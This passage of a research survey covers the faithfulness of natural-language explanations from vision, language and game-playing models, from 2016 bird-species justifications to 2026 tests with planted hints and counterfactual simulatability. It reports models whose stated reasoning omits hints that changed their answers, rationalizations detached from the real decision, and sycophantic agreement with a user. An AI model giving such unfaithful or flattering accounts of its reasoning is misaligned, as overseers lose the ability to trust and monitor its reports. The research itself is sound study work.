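Suppose the captioner produces the generic sentence 60% of the time and the specific one 40% of the time, and a single parameter $\theta$ controls the split, with $p(\text{specific}) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. If it samples the specific sentence, REINFORCE changes $\theta$ by $0.90 \times 0.6 = +0.54$. If it samples the generic one, the change is $-0.30 \times 0.4 = -0.12$. Sampling either sentence makes it more likely, but the increase is larger for the specific one. The average change is $0.4 \times 0.54 - 0.6 \times 0.12 = +0.144$, which raises the probability of the specific sentence from 40% to 43.5%. The relevance loss may lower that probability if the person who described this photograph wrote only that the bird was small and red.

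If the image classifier had learned to recognise cardinals by the snow behind them, the sentence about the crest and the black face would still receive a reward of 0.90, because the reward depends only on the sentence and the correct species. The reward would be the same even if the image classifier had got the species wrong. A sentence about snow would accurately describe how the image classifier reached its decision, but it would get very little reward, since the sentence classifier can hardly use snow to distinguish one red bird from another. The captioner receives the image classifier's features, which may well include the snow, but nothing in the training favours a sentence that reports which features decided the label.

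The sentence classifier doesn't receive the photograph either, so "a black face" would get the same reward even if the cardinal had its back to the camera. Only the relevance loss discourages the captioner from naming a typical feature that isn't visible.

### What the bird experiments found

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full captioner with four reduced versions. They used CIDEr to score each sentence against human descriptions of the same photograph. They also compared each sentence with the human sentences for all 200 species and recorded the rank of the correct species. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five sentences for each of 91 photographs by how well they explained the species.

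| Input | Discriminative reward | CIDEr | Rank of correct species (1 to 200) | Bird watchers' mean rank (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species only | no | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Photograph only | no | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Photograph and species | no | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Photograph only | yes | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Photograph and species | yes | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

The full version was best on every measure, but the bird watchers' ranks are all close to 3, which is what random ranking would give. Their second choice was the version that never receives the photograph and writes the same sentence for every bird of a species. That version also matched the descriptions of individual photographs slightly better than the plain captioner did, so a captioner can evidently do fairly well by describing the typical features of a species.

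The frozen sentence classifier identified the correct species for 59% of the full captioner's sentences and 22% of the plain captioner's. Hendricks and colleagues considered this score unfair because some of the captioners had been trained to raise it. The score does show how strongly the reward shaped the text, since the classifier was correct for only 22% of sentences written by people.

They also gave the captioner false species labels. When they labelled a cliff swallow or a Baltimore oriole as a painted bunting, a very colourful bird, it named colours that were not in the photograph. It described the orange-yellow oriole as red and yellow, so the photograph still had some influence. In another comparison, the species-only version described every downy woodpecker as having a red spot on its head, while the full version mentioned the spot only for the bird that had one.

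### Checking phrases against the photograph

A *phrase-critic* was introduced to address sentences that mention typical features absent from the photograph. In the version in *Grounding Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2018), the 2016 captioner samples 100 sentences for a photograph. A set of grammatical rules extracts phrases such as "red beak" from each sentence, and a grounding model, trained on other photographs, finds the image region that best matches each phrase and scores the match. These scores aren't comparable across phrases. A correct "yellow belly" may score much lower than a correct "yellow eye" because a belly has vaguer edges. The critic, a small network, therefore combines all the phrases, regions and scores into one relevance score $S$ for the sentence. The system discards sentences to which the captioner assigns too low a probability and keeps the remaining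 one with the highest $S$.

The critic learns from pairs of sentences. One is a human description, with score $S^p$, and the other is a copy with some details changed, with score $S^n$. A "red head" might become a "black head", for example. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max(0,\; S^n - S^p + 1),$$

which reaches zero once the true sentence scores at least one point higher than the altered one.

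*Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test on 100 photographs, in which 85% of the features mentioned were in the picture, compared with 79% when the system chose sentences by fluency alone. On 2,000 photographs in the 2018 paper, crowd workers accepted 78.0% of phrases with the critic and 76.6% without it. The critic made a larger difference to the share of sentences with no wrong phrases, which was about 60% with it and 52% without it. The paper's text and table give slightly different figures. Hendricks and colleagues suggest that the difference was larger because they trained the critic on whole sentences, but a preference for sentences with fewer phrases would produce the same pattern. In one error, the system wrote that a black-beaked bird holding a red fruit had a red beak.

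The critic did better on FOIL, a collection of captions in which one word is wrong. It scored 87.0% at telling correct captions from altered ones, against 64.1% for the best earlier model in the comparison. It found the wrong word in 73.7% of cases, against 39.8% for the grounding model alone.

Hendricks and colleagues also used the critic in reverse, to explain why a bird is *not* some other species. They took features of the other species and picked the one with the lowest score for the photograph. One resulting explanation was that a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it lacks a long flat bill. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language* (2018) applies the same method. The critic makes justifications more likely to be true of the input, but it does not show that the features they mention, such as the bill, affected the classifier's decision.

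### Learning from human reasons

The bird captioner learned from descriptions because nobody had collected explanations. Park, Hendricks and colleagues collected two sets of them in *Multimodal Explanations* (2018). VQA-X has 41,817 explanations of answers to questions about photographs, such as whether a meal is healthy. It leaves out questions too simple to explain, such as the colour of a banana, and includes pairs of similar photographs for which the same question has different answers. ACT-X has 54,090 explanations for 18,030 photographs of 397 activities. The annotators knew the correct activity and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because". People also outlined the evidence in some of the photographs.

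The model first answers the question, using attention over the image. A separate explainer then receives the image, the question and the predicted answer, computes a second attention map, and passes the result to an LSTM that writes the reason. Training uses only the correct answers and human explanations, so the explainer has to learn where to attend without outlines of the relevant image regions.

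Park and colleagues asked people to compare generated explanations with human ones, using 1,000 cases from each collection, all of which the model had answered correctly. In another test, the model had answered half the cases correctly. People saw the photograph, the question, the correct answer and the explanation, but not the model's answer, and guessed whether the model had been right.

| Version | As good as a human explanation or better, VQA-X | Same, ACT-X | Correct guesses about the model, VQA-X | Same, ACT-X |
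|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 57.5% | 51.5% |
| Trained on descriptions | 34.5% | 22.9% | 66.5% | 72.5% |
| Explainer without attention | 40.1% | 21.4% | 61.5% | 76.5% |
| Full model | 45.1% | 38.2% | 70.0% | 80.5% |

The 2016 method for explaining bird classifications, retrained on descriptions of the activities, scored 17.4% on ACT-X when its explanations were compared with human ones. Training on real explanations instead of descriptions improved results.

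The guessing test is more interesting because it measures whether an explanation tells people something about the model. It does, because the explainer receives the predicted answer and its text tends to reveal that answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrongly answers "vacuuming" and the explanation describes vacuuming. Anyone who knows the correct activity can then tell that the model got it wrong, without learning why.

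The attention maps support the same conclusion. Park and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each map and the regions people had outlined, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. On VQA-X, the explainer's map scored 0.34 and the answering model's 0.22. On ACT-X, the scores were 0.39 and 0.01. Park and colleagues count this as a success for learning to point through text. But it also means that on ACT-X the explainer points to evidence that looks right to people, while the attention that led to the answer was elsewhere. In the earlier version of the paper, they had noted that the model need not attend to the same evidence when it decides and when it justifies, and had proposed showing users both maps for comparison.

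### Tying the explainer to a driving controller

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to close this gap during training. Their controller takes video from a car's dashboard camera, attends to regions of each frame and predicts the car's acceleration and change of course. They trained it first and then froze it. An LSTM explainer receives the predicted commands along with image features and writes what the car is doing and why. There are three versions:

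- With *strong alignment*, the explainer has no spatial attention of its own and works from the features that the controller's attention selected.
- With *weak alignment*, the explainer computes its own attention map, and training penalises differences from the controller's map.
- With *rationalization*, the explainer computes its own map without any penalty.

The penalty in weak alignment is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With $\alpha^c_{t,i}$ for the controller's attention to region $i$ at time $t$ and $\alpha^j_{t,i}$ for the explainer's,

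$$L_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\,\big(\log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i}\big).$$

It is large when the explainer neglects a region to which the controller gives a lot of weight.

The training text comes from BDD-X, a collection of 6,984 videos with over 77 hours of human driving. Annotators imagined that they were driving instructors and wrote down what the driver did and why. Kim and colleagues say that these explanations are rationalizations by observers, and that no human can give an account of what the controller was computing.

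They compared the generated explanations with the annotators' using a variant of CIDEr, and had three judges rate explanations for 250 video clips. In some runs they trained the controller to attend to fewer regions, which improved the explanations but raised its average acceleration error from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

| Explainer | CIDEr, ordinary controller | CIDEr, controller with concentrated attention | Judged correct |
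|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | 62.0 | not reported | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 62.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 64.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

In the judges' ratings, the two aligned versions used the controller with concentrated attention, while rationalization used the ordinary one. Weak alignment beat rationalization by two percentage points, or five clips out of 250. With the same controller, alignment improved the CIDEr score by only 0.2 to 2.2 points.

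Small differences are unsurprising because both measures score agreement with people, so an aligned explainer could be more faithful without scoring higher. In one example, the controller attended to the car ahead, and the aligned explainers generated the explanation that the car in front was moving slowly. The rationalizing explainer's attention missed that car, and it generated the explanation that the vehicle was turning right.

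Even so, alignment constrains only which image regions the explainer draws on. If a region contains both a braking car and a red light, the explainer can name the light even if the controller responded to the car. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that a region can receive attention without affecting the controller's output. An earlier method finds such regions by testing their effect on the output and removes them from the attention map, but Kim and colleagues left combining it with their explainer to future work.

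### Reasons for a game agent's moves

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, wanted a game-playing agent to give the reasons a person would give for the same move, without trying to report how the agent chose it. The game was Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping onto logs. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, matched 225 remarks to moves, and wrote a grammar that generates similar sentences for any situation. An encoder-decoder network, of the kind used for translation, then learned to produce one of these sentences from the move and the board before and after it.

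On new situations, the network produced a sentence of the type given by the grammar's rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common type would have been correct 17% to 20% of the time. The network's input contains nothing about how the agent chose the move, so an agent with a different strategy would get the same explanation whenever it made the same move on the same board.

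In one study, 53 people watched three robots perform the same task in the same way. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numerical values it assigned to its options. Of these outputs, only the numbers came from the robot's decision process. People were most satisfied with the rationalizing robot and least satisfied with the one that displayed numbers. One participant said the explanations helped them get into the robot's mind.

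Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, replaced the grammar with over 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 players. In a study with 128 people, the generated reasons scored higher than randomly chosen human reasons and lower than the best human ones on four scales: confidence in the character, human-likeness, justification and understandability. The moves in this study came from human players, so the ratings don't test whether the text explains an artificial agent.

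A further study with 65 people compared a version of the generator that received the whole board with one that received only a window of 7 by 7 squares around the frog, which is as much as a learning agent needs to play well. The whole-board version made 48 people more confident in the agent, often because it seemed to plan further ahead, while 15 chose the other version. So for an agent that plays from the small window, people would prefer explanations that can mention parts of the board the agent never received as input.

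### The case for reasons that need not be introspective

Hendricks and colleagues argued in 2016 that people who don't know how computer vision works may find justifications more useful than a report about an active filter, which means nothing to them. Park and colleagues noted that people's own explanations do not always match their initial reasoning. Ehsan and colleagues based their argument on this mismatch, since listeners accept that even reasons made up on the spot give some insight. They argued that a machine that explained itself in the same way would be quick and easy to understand, and that more technical methods could supplement it where accuracy matters.

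This argument is reasonable when the user wants to learn about the subject. "It has a red eye" helps someone recognise a western grebe, whatever the classifier used. The argument is much weaker in the situation Ehsan and colleagues use to introduce their paper, where a robot fails and its operator needs to know why in order to retrain it or report a bug. A sentence about what a person might have been thinking could lead the operator to look for the wrong fault. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction for cars, writing that rationalizations can help passengers accept the vehicle but are less helpful for understanding what causes its behaviour.

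Lee, Kim and Ro (2019) applied the method to medicine in *Generation of Multimodal Justification Using Visual Word Constraint Model*, attaching an explainer to a frozen network that classifies breast masses as benign or malignant. With ordinary captioning training, only 4% of the explainer's sentences were new, and the rest were exact copies from the training set. Adding a loss from a sentence classifier, much like the 2016 reward, raised this to 44%. The sentence classifier checks whether the text implies the correct shape and margin of the mass, so it again tests the text against the image and not against what the diagnosis network relied on, a distinction that matters more in medicine.

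### One model for the answer and the reason

Ehsan and colleagues mention training one model to output both the classification and the explanation, instead of using a separate explainer. Vision-language models now do something similar. The same language model receives the image vectors, writes the answer and, if the user asks why, writes the reason. This removes the need to align two networks. But when the reason comes after the answer, the model generates it from text that already contains the answer, much as Park and colleagues' explainer received the predicted answer. It can still justify a mistake as fluently as a correct answer. Many models can also write out their reasoning first, and the answer can then depend on that reasoning, although the model may still reach the answer in some other way.

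## Tests that separate faithful from convincing explanations, 2018 to 2026

When one network produces both an answer and an explanation for it, the two come from the same hidden states. The explanation can still be false, because the network may use different information from those states for each. Researchers have developed several tests to detect this, most of which change the input and compare the effects on the answer and the explanation.

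### One vector for the answer and the explanation

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected annotators' explanations for the labels in SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, a premise entails a hypothesis ("entailment"), contradicts it ("contradiction") or does neither ("neutral"). In one pair, the premise is that an adult dressed in black holds a stick, and the hypothesis is that an adult is walking away empty-handed. The annotator explained the label "contradiction" by writing that holding a stick implies using hands.

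Their model uses an LSTM to turn the premise into a vector $u$ and the hypothesis into a vector $v$, and combines them:

$$f = [u,\; v,\; |u-v|,\; u \odot v].$$

A classifier computes the label from $f$. A decoder also receives $f$, takes the predicted label as its first word, and writes the explanation. Training minimises

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.6$. Nothing in this sum rewards an explanation for naming the information that the classifier used.

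This *predict-then-explain* model chose the correct label for 83.96% of test pairs, about the same as a model without explanations. Camburu and colleagues then read its output for the first 100 pairs. Among the 80 with correct labels, only 34.68% of the explanations were correct, counting partial credit.

They also tried the opposite order, *explain-then-predict*. One network writes an explanation without being given a label, and another chooses the label from that explanation alone. The best version got 81.71% of labels and 64.27% of explanations correct. They tuned the predict-then-explain model for correct labels and the explain-then-predict model for its explanations, so the two differ in more than order.

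In the explain-then-predict model, the explanation determines the label, although it needn't reveal how the first network arrived at it. The design can also reduce accuracy. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested it on CoS-E, a collection of common-sense questions with human explanations. A model that received only the human explanation and the answer choices was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a model that also received the question. On e-SNLI, whose annotators were told to write self-contained explanations, the difference was only one point.

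A correct label is weak evidence that a model compared the premise with the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues trained a network that received only the hypothesis, and it got 66 of the first 100 labels right but only about 7 of the explanations. Words such as "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions, so a classifier can learn to rely on them. An explanation that imitates human ones would hardly ever mention this reliance.

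### Provoking contradictory explanations

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for cases where the explain-then-predict model contradicted itself. They trained a second network to generate a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation. They then took one of the model's explanations, turned it into a contradictory statement (by deleting "not", for example), and used the second network to find a hypothesis that might lead the model to make that statement. Finally, they ran the original model on the new hypothesis.

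In one example, the premise was that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model chose "entailment" and wrote "Snowboarding is done outside." For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", it chose "contradiction" and wrote "Snowboarding is not done outside." From 9,824 test examples, the search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic, which suggests about 443 usable pairs. A manual search found no contradictions, so they may be rare in ordinary use.

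A contradiction means that at least one explanation is unfaithful or at least one decision was faulty. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that detects a dog in a photograph when given one question but misses it when given another. Its two explanations would contradict each other, yet both would be faithful. In the snowboarding case, a faulty decision seems more likely. That model computes its label from the explanation alone, so the false sentence about snowboarding produced the wrong label.

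### Noise and shared evidence

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether a model's answer and explanation depend on the same internal computation. They trained T5, a transformer with 220 million parameters, to write an answer followed by an explanation. In their noise test, they added random numbers to the vector of every input token and increased the variance $\sigma^2$ step by step. If the answer becomes much worse at a noise level where the explanation is still good, or the other way round, the model probably computes them separately.

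One question was what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Up to a variance of 15, the model answered "have fun" and gave a reason that fit. At 20, it gave neither that answer nor a usable reason, only fragments such as "a hamburger is a hamburger". Across the collection, answers and explanations also broke down in about the same range.

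The model passed, but the test is easy to pass, so a failed test would have been much more informative. Two unrelated models, one for answers and one for explanations, would probably also fail together if both received garbled input.

Their other test checks whether the answer and the explanation rely on the same words. For each input token with vector $x_i$, they compute

$$a_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} s \rVert_1,$$

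which measures how strongly a tiny change to that vector would change the score $s$ of the answer. They remove the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens with the highest values, retrain the model on what is left, and measure the quality of its explanations. The explanations got worse than after random deletions. Removing the tokens that mattered most to the explanation likewise made the answers worse.

This is better evidence of a connection, but it concerns only which words matter. An answer and its explanation can both depend on the word "friends" while the explanation misstates how that word affected the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues call both properties necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

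### Helping an observer without giving away the answer

A model is *simulatable* to the extent that an observer can predict its output. An explanation can improve the observer's predictions just by restating the answer, as in Park and colleagues' vacuuming example, so better predictions don't necessarily mean that the explanation contains information about the model.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, try to remove this effect. Their observer is another T5 model, trained to predict the first model's answers. An explanation *leaks* if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the question. For each group, leaking and non-leaking, they calculate how much the explanation adds to the observer's accuracy when it already has the question. The score, LAS, is the plain average of the two gains:

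$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}).$$

As an invented example, suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. For these, the observer is right 81 times without the explanation and 90 times with it, a gain of 10 percentage points. For the other ten, the observer is right 6 times without the explanation and 5 times with it, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises from 87% to 95%, but LAS is zero.

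Hase and colleagues applied this to human explanations and four kinds of model:

| Source of the explanation | LAS, SNLI | Observer's accuracy, SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | Observer's accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 98.4% | 14.7 | 90.1% |
| One model for both tasks, explains without its answer | −15.8 | 93.7% | −7.1 | 81.1% |
| One model for both tasks, explains its answer | 4.3 | 100.0% | −1.3 | 92.3% |
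| Explains first, then answers | 0.6 | 93.9% | 3.8 | 82.2% |
| Explains every possible answer, then chooses | 6.7 | 99.8% | 10.3 | 88.5% |

On CoS-E, the observer was more accurate with explanations from the model that explains its own answer than with human explanations, but the model's LAS was slightly negative because most of its advantage came from leaking. About 85% of human explanations on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI also leak, so leaking isn't a defect in itself. But it makes the SNLI scores unreliable, because the few explanations that don't leak count for half the total. The best model's score on SNLI has a margin of error of 4.5 points.

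Hase and colleagues also had crowd workers rate explanations on a five-point scale. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, and LAS did not correlate well with the ratings. This is direct evidence that people can like an explanation for reasons that have little to do with how much it helps them understand the model.

Even a high LAS applies only to the question the model has already answered. An explanation could help an observer predict "have fun" by supplying a missing fact about hamburgers and friends, whether or not the model used that fact.

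### Inserted words and removed objects

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert a word into the input and run the model again. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the inserted word, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

In an invented example, a model predicts that "A dog runs across a field" entails "An animal is outdoors". Someone inserts "muddy" before "field", and the model switches to "neutral", with the explanation that a dog is not necessarily outdoors. "Muddy" changed the answer but is missing from the explanation.

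The inserted words were chosen either at random or by an editor, a network trained to find insertions that change the answer. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the random version with 20 insertions per input, placing an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. In the 2023 results, the editor found an insertion that led to an unfaithful explanation for up to 46% of inputs, depending on the model and the dataset. With random insertions included, the highest figure was 59%. These figures count an input if the search finds a single unfaithful explanation, so they are not error rates for ordinary inputs, and a longer search would find more.

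The test can also fail a faithful explanation or pass an unfaithful one. If "muddy" stopped the model from recognising the field as an outdoor place, then "not necessarily outdoors" may accurately describe its decision. An explanation that copies the whole input will always pass. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* would count this among the tests that only compare a model's outputs with one another.

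Noah Siegel and colleagues proposed a finer version in 2024, which measures whether explanations mention an inserted word more often when it has a larger effect. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies both versions to photographs. An image editor removes one small object, such as a backpack, and the model answers the same question about both pictures. With $p_k$ and $q_k$ for the probability of answer $k$ before and after, the effect of the removal is

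$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|.$$

If the probabilities of three answers go from 70%, 20% and 10% to 40%, 50% and 10%, the effect is 0.3. A language model then checks whether either explanation mentions the object, and the score is the correlation between mentions and effects.

The paper tests eight open models on about 5,300 pairs of pictures. For explanations written after the answer, the average correlation was 0.30 on general questions and 0.26 on an image version of SNLI. For *chain of thought*, reasoning that the model writes before it answers, the figures were 0.20 and 0.13. The yes-or-no version of the test gave average scores between 0.90 and 0.95 in every condition, mainly because removing a small object rarely changes the answer and an unchanged answer counts as a pass.

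The editing itself had some effect, since one model changed 3.6% of its answers when the editor redrew pictures without removing anything, compared with 9.4% when an object was removed. More surprisingly, explanations written after the answer scored higher than reasoning written before it, even though only the earlier reasoning could have influenced the answer. This may be because a model explaining a finished answer can pick out the objects that support it, while reasoning written beforehand has to cover several possibilities. If so, a higher correlation would not mean that the model gives a better account of how it decided.

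In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) test an explanation by editing the things it cites and checking whether the answer and the explanation change accordingly. Unlike the removal test, which detects omissions, this can detect a false claim that something mattered. On 120 selected questions, they found substantial gaps between what models cited and what affected their answers.

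### Planted hints

A hint about the answer influences a model more strongly than an odd adjective does, and leaving it out of an explanation is harder to defend. Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this problem in 2023 by showing that models interpret evidence selectively to support an answer that something in the prompt seems to have already determined. In the usual test, researchers add a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changed the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

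Hase and Potts (2026) report in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* that their six main types of hint changed the exam answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, 35% of the time. To measure whether the model's reasoning acknowledges a hint, they give the reasoning to a second language model, the monitor, which predicts what the answer would have been without the hint. On SNLI, the monitor initially detected only 12% of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer.

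In this test, the researchers know one real cause of the answer because they planted it, so they can tell when the reasoning leaves out something important. But a model that mentions every planted hint may still misreport other influences on its answer. The test also becomes less useful as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hints mislead newer models less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

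### Predicting answers to changed questions

An explanation that doesn't mention a hint or inserted word isn't perfectly faithful. But Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. If so, explanations can still have value despite the 46% from the word-insertion test, and the T5 model's explanations may be unfaithful even though it succeeded in the noise test.

*Counterfactual simulatability* measures how well an observer can use a model's explanation to predict its answer to a changed input, so an explanation that only restates the original answer is not enough. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, an observer should be able to predict what it will say about a similar but younger patient.

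The changed input has to be close to the original. Mayne and colleagues discuss an earlier example in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea, and the observer then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. That answer depends mostly on what the model has learned about dollar bills. Mayne and colleagues therefore use real records from seven collections, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, and pair each record with another that differs in at most two features, for a total of 7,000 pairs.

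An observer, again a language model, sees the original question and answer and predicts the answer to the paired question, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the *normalized simulatability gain*:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, it has achieved 6 of a possible 20 points, so NSG is 30%.

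Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five other models or family members as observers. Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%, or an accuracy gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average NSG was 6.0% for moral dilemmas and 42.8% for diabetes. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

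Some explanations misled observers. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after receiving the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it steered the car into the men instead of letting it continue.

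An explanation might help simply because it is sensible, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They did this for the three best models in each family:

| Family | NSG, own explanations | NSG, another model's explanations | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
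| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations were better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of *privileged information*, which an outsider could not get from the model's input and output. They acknowledge that some of the advantage may come from reasoning the model wrote before answering. But the Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, and they don't write such reasoning.

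The advantage is consistent but small. Roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when another model wrote the explanation, so most of it doesn't depend on special access. Even the rest doesn't have to come from a record of the particular decision. A model that gives a lot of weight to cholesterol will probably do so both when it diagnoses a patient and when it writes about heart disease, even if it keeps no record of how it reached the diagnosis.

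Random variation in the models' answers also limits the score, but it doesn't account for most of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, an observer that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6%. Mayne and colleagues caution that these are averages from settings where the models had no obvious reason to mislead.

### Training models to give more faithful reasons

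Hase and Potts train models to increase counterfactual simulatability, a proposed measure of faithfulness. They reward reasoning that lets a monitor predict the model's answer to a changed question. When the reasoning doesn't allow this, the model rewrites it, and training makes the successful version more likely and the failed one less likely.

With planted hints on SNLI, the share of influenced answers that the monitor detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms on fewer than 3% of uninfluenced answers. Hase and Potts combine both kinds of error in one score, the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of uninfluenced answers that the monitor correctly identifies. This score rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. The trained model still goes along with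 her opinion, but now writes that it is adjusting its response to match.

Hase and Potts also trained models separately on more general changes, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. The observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of the four collections this gain came from more consistent answers, not better reasoning. There was no improvement on exam questions. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Mayne and colleagues, because Hase and Potts selected questions on which the model's behaviour would surprise the observer.

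The ability to report hints extended to types of hint absent from training, but no transfer appeared between hints and general questions. The ability barely extended even to hints *against* an answer, such as a fake code comment marking one choice as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the combined score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. The model seems to have learned to report a particular kind of influence, which is useful for monitoring but is far from a general ability to explain its decisions.

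## First methods for putting internal vectors into words, 2017 to 2024

The explanations described so far all accompany an output, such as a label or a move in a game. From 2017 on, some researchers tried to put internal vectors into words directly, whether or not there was a decision to explain.

### Messages between recurrent agents

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) studied pairs of recurrent networks that learn to play cooperative games. In one game, two cars have to cross an intersection without colliding, and neither can see the other. At every step, each network receives its own observation, its memory vector and the other car's message, and produces an action, a new memory vector and a new message, which is a vector of 64 numbers. The networks develop their code for these messages during training, because a useful code earns more reward. A person can't tell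 from the numbers alone whether a successful pair is exchanging exact coordinates or just announcing when they enter the intersection.

Nobody speaks both this code and English, so there are no translated examples to learn from. Andreas and colleagues instead treat a message and an English phrase as equivalent if they would lead a listener to the same belief about the sender's situation. With $x_a$ for what the sender observes, $x_b$ for what the listener observes and $z$ for a message, the listener's belief is

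$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x'_a} p(z \mid x'_a)\,p(x'_a, x_b)}.$$

The mismatch between a message $z$ and a phrase $z'$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two beliefs, averaged over the situations in which both are likely to occur:

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\beta(z, X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', X_b)\big) \mid z, z'\big].$$

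The translation is the phrase with the smallest $q$. To learn how people use phrases, Andreas and colleagues recorded nearly 400 driving games between human players and trained a small network to predict a player's words from the situation.

A conventional translator would choose the phrase that people use most often in the same situations. In an invented example, a car sends a certain message almost only while crossing, so a listener who receives it should be 95% sure that the car is crossing. People who are crossing mostly say "ok", but they say it just as often when waiting, so a listener who hears it is only 50% sure. A few say "crossing now", which makes a listener 90% sure. The conventional method picks "ok" because it is more common. Belief matching picks the rarer but more informative "crossing now", because its $q$ is 0.02, compared with 0.49 for "ok".

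Andreas and colleagues also considered choosing the phrase that leads the listener to act correctly, but rejected it because it can require a false translation. In their example, one language has a name for each of three shapes, and the other has words only for "few sides" and "many sides". If a listener has to pull a lever for large or small shapes, the translation of "hexagon" that produces the right action may be "few sides". They wanted users to form true beliefs about the system, so they accepted some loss of performance. For a simplified game with one message and rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that the loss is at most $\sqrt{2D}$ if the mismatch $q$ is at most $D$. When $D$ is 0.02, the bound is 0.2, which isn't very tight.

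In a colour-naming game, a simulated human listener did slightly better with translated network messages than with messages from people. In the much harder driving game, the listener had to choose which of two situations a car's message came from. It chose correctly 57% of the time with belief matching, 45% with conventional translation, 50% with random phrases and 77% with messages from human players.

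This method tests whether a translation conveys the same information about the sender's situation as the vector does. But it can choose only from phrases that people used in the game, and it needs a way to sample the possible situations. Such sampling is feasible for two cars at an intersection but much less so for a language model, which may be processing any text.

### Describing when a neuron fires

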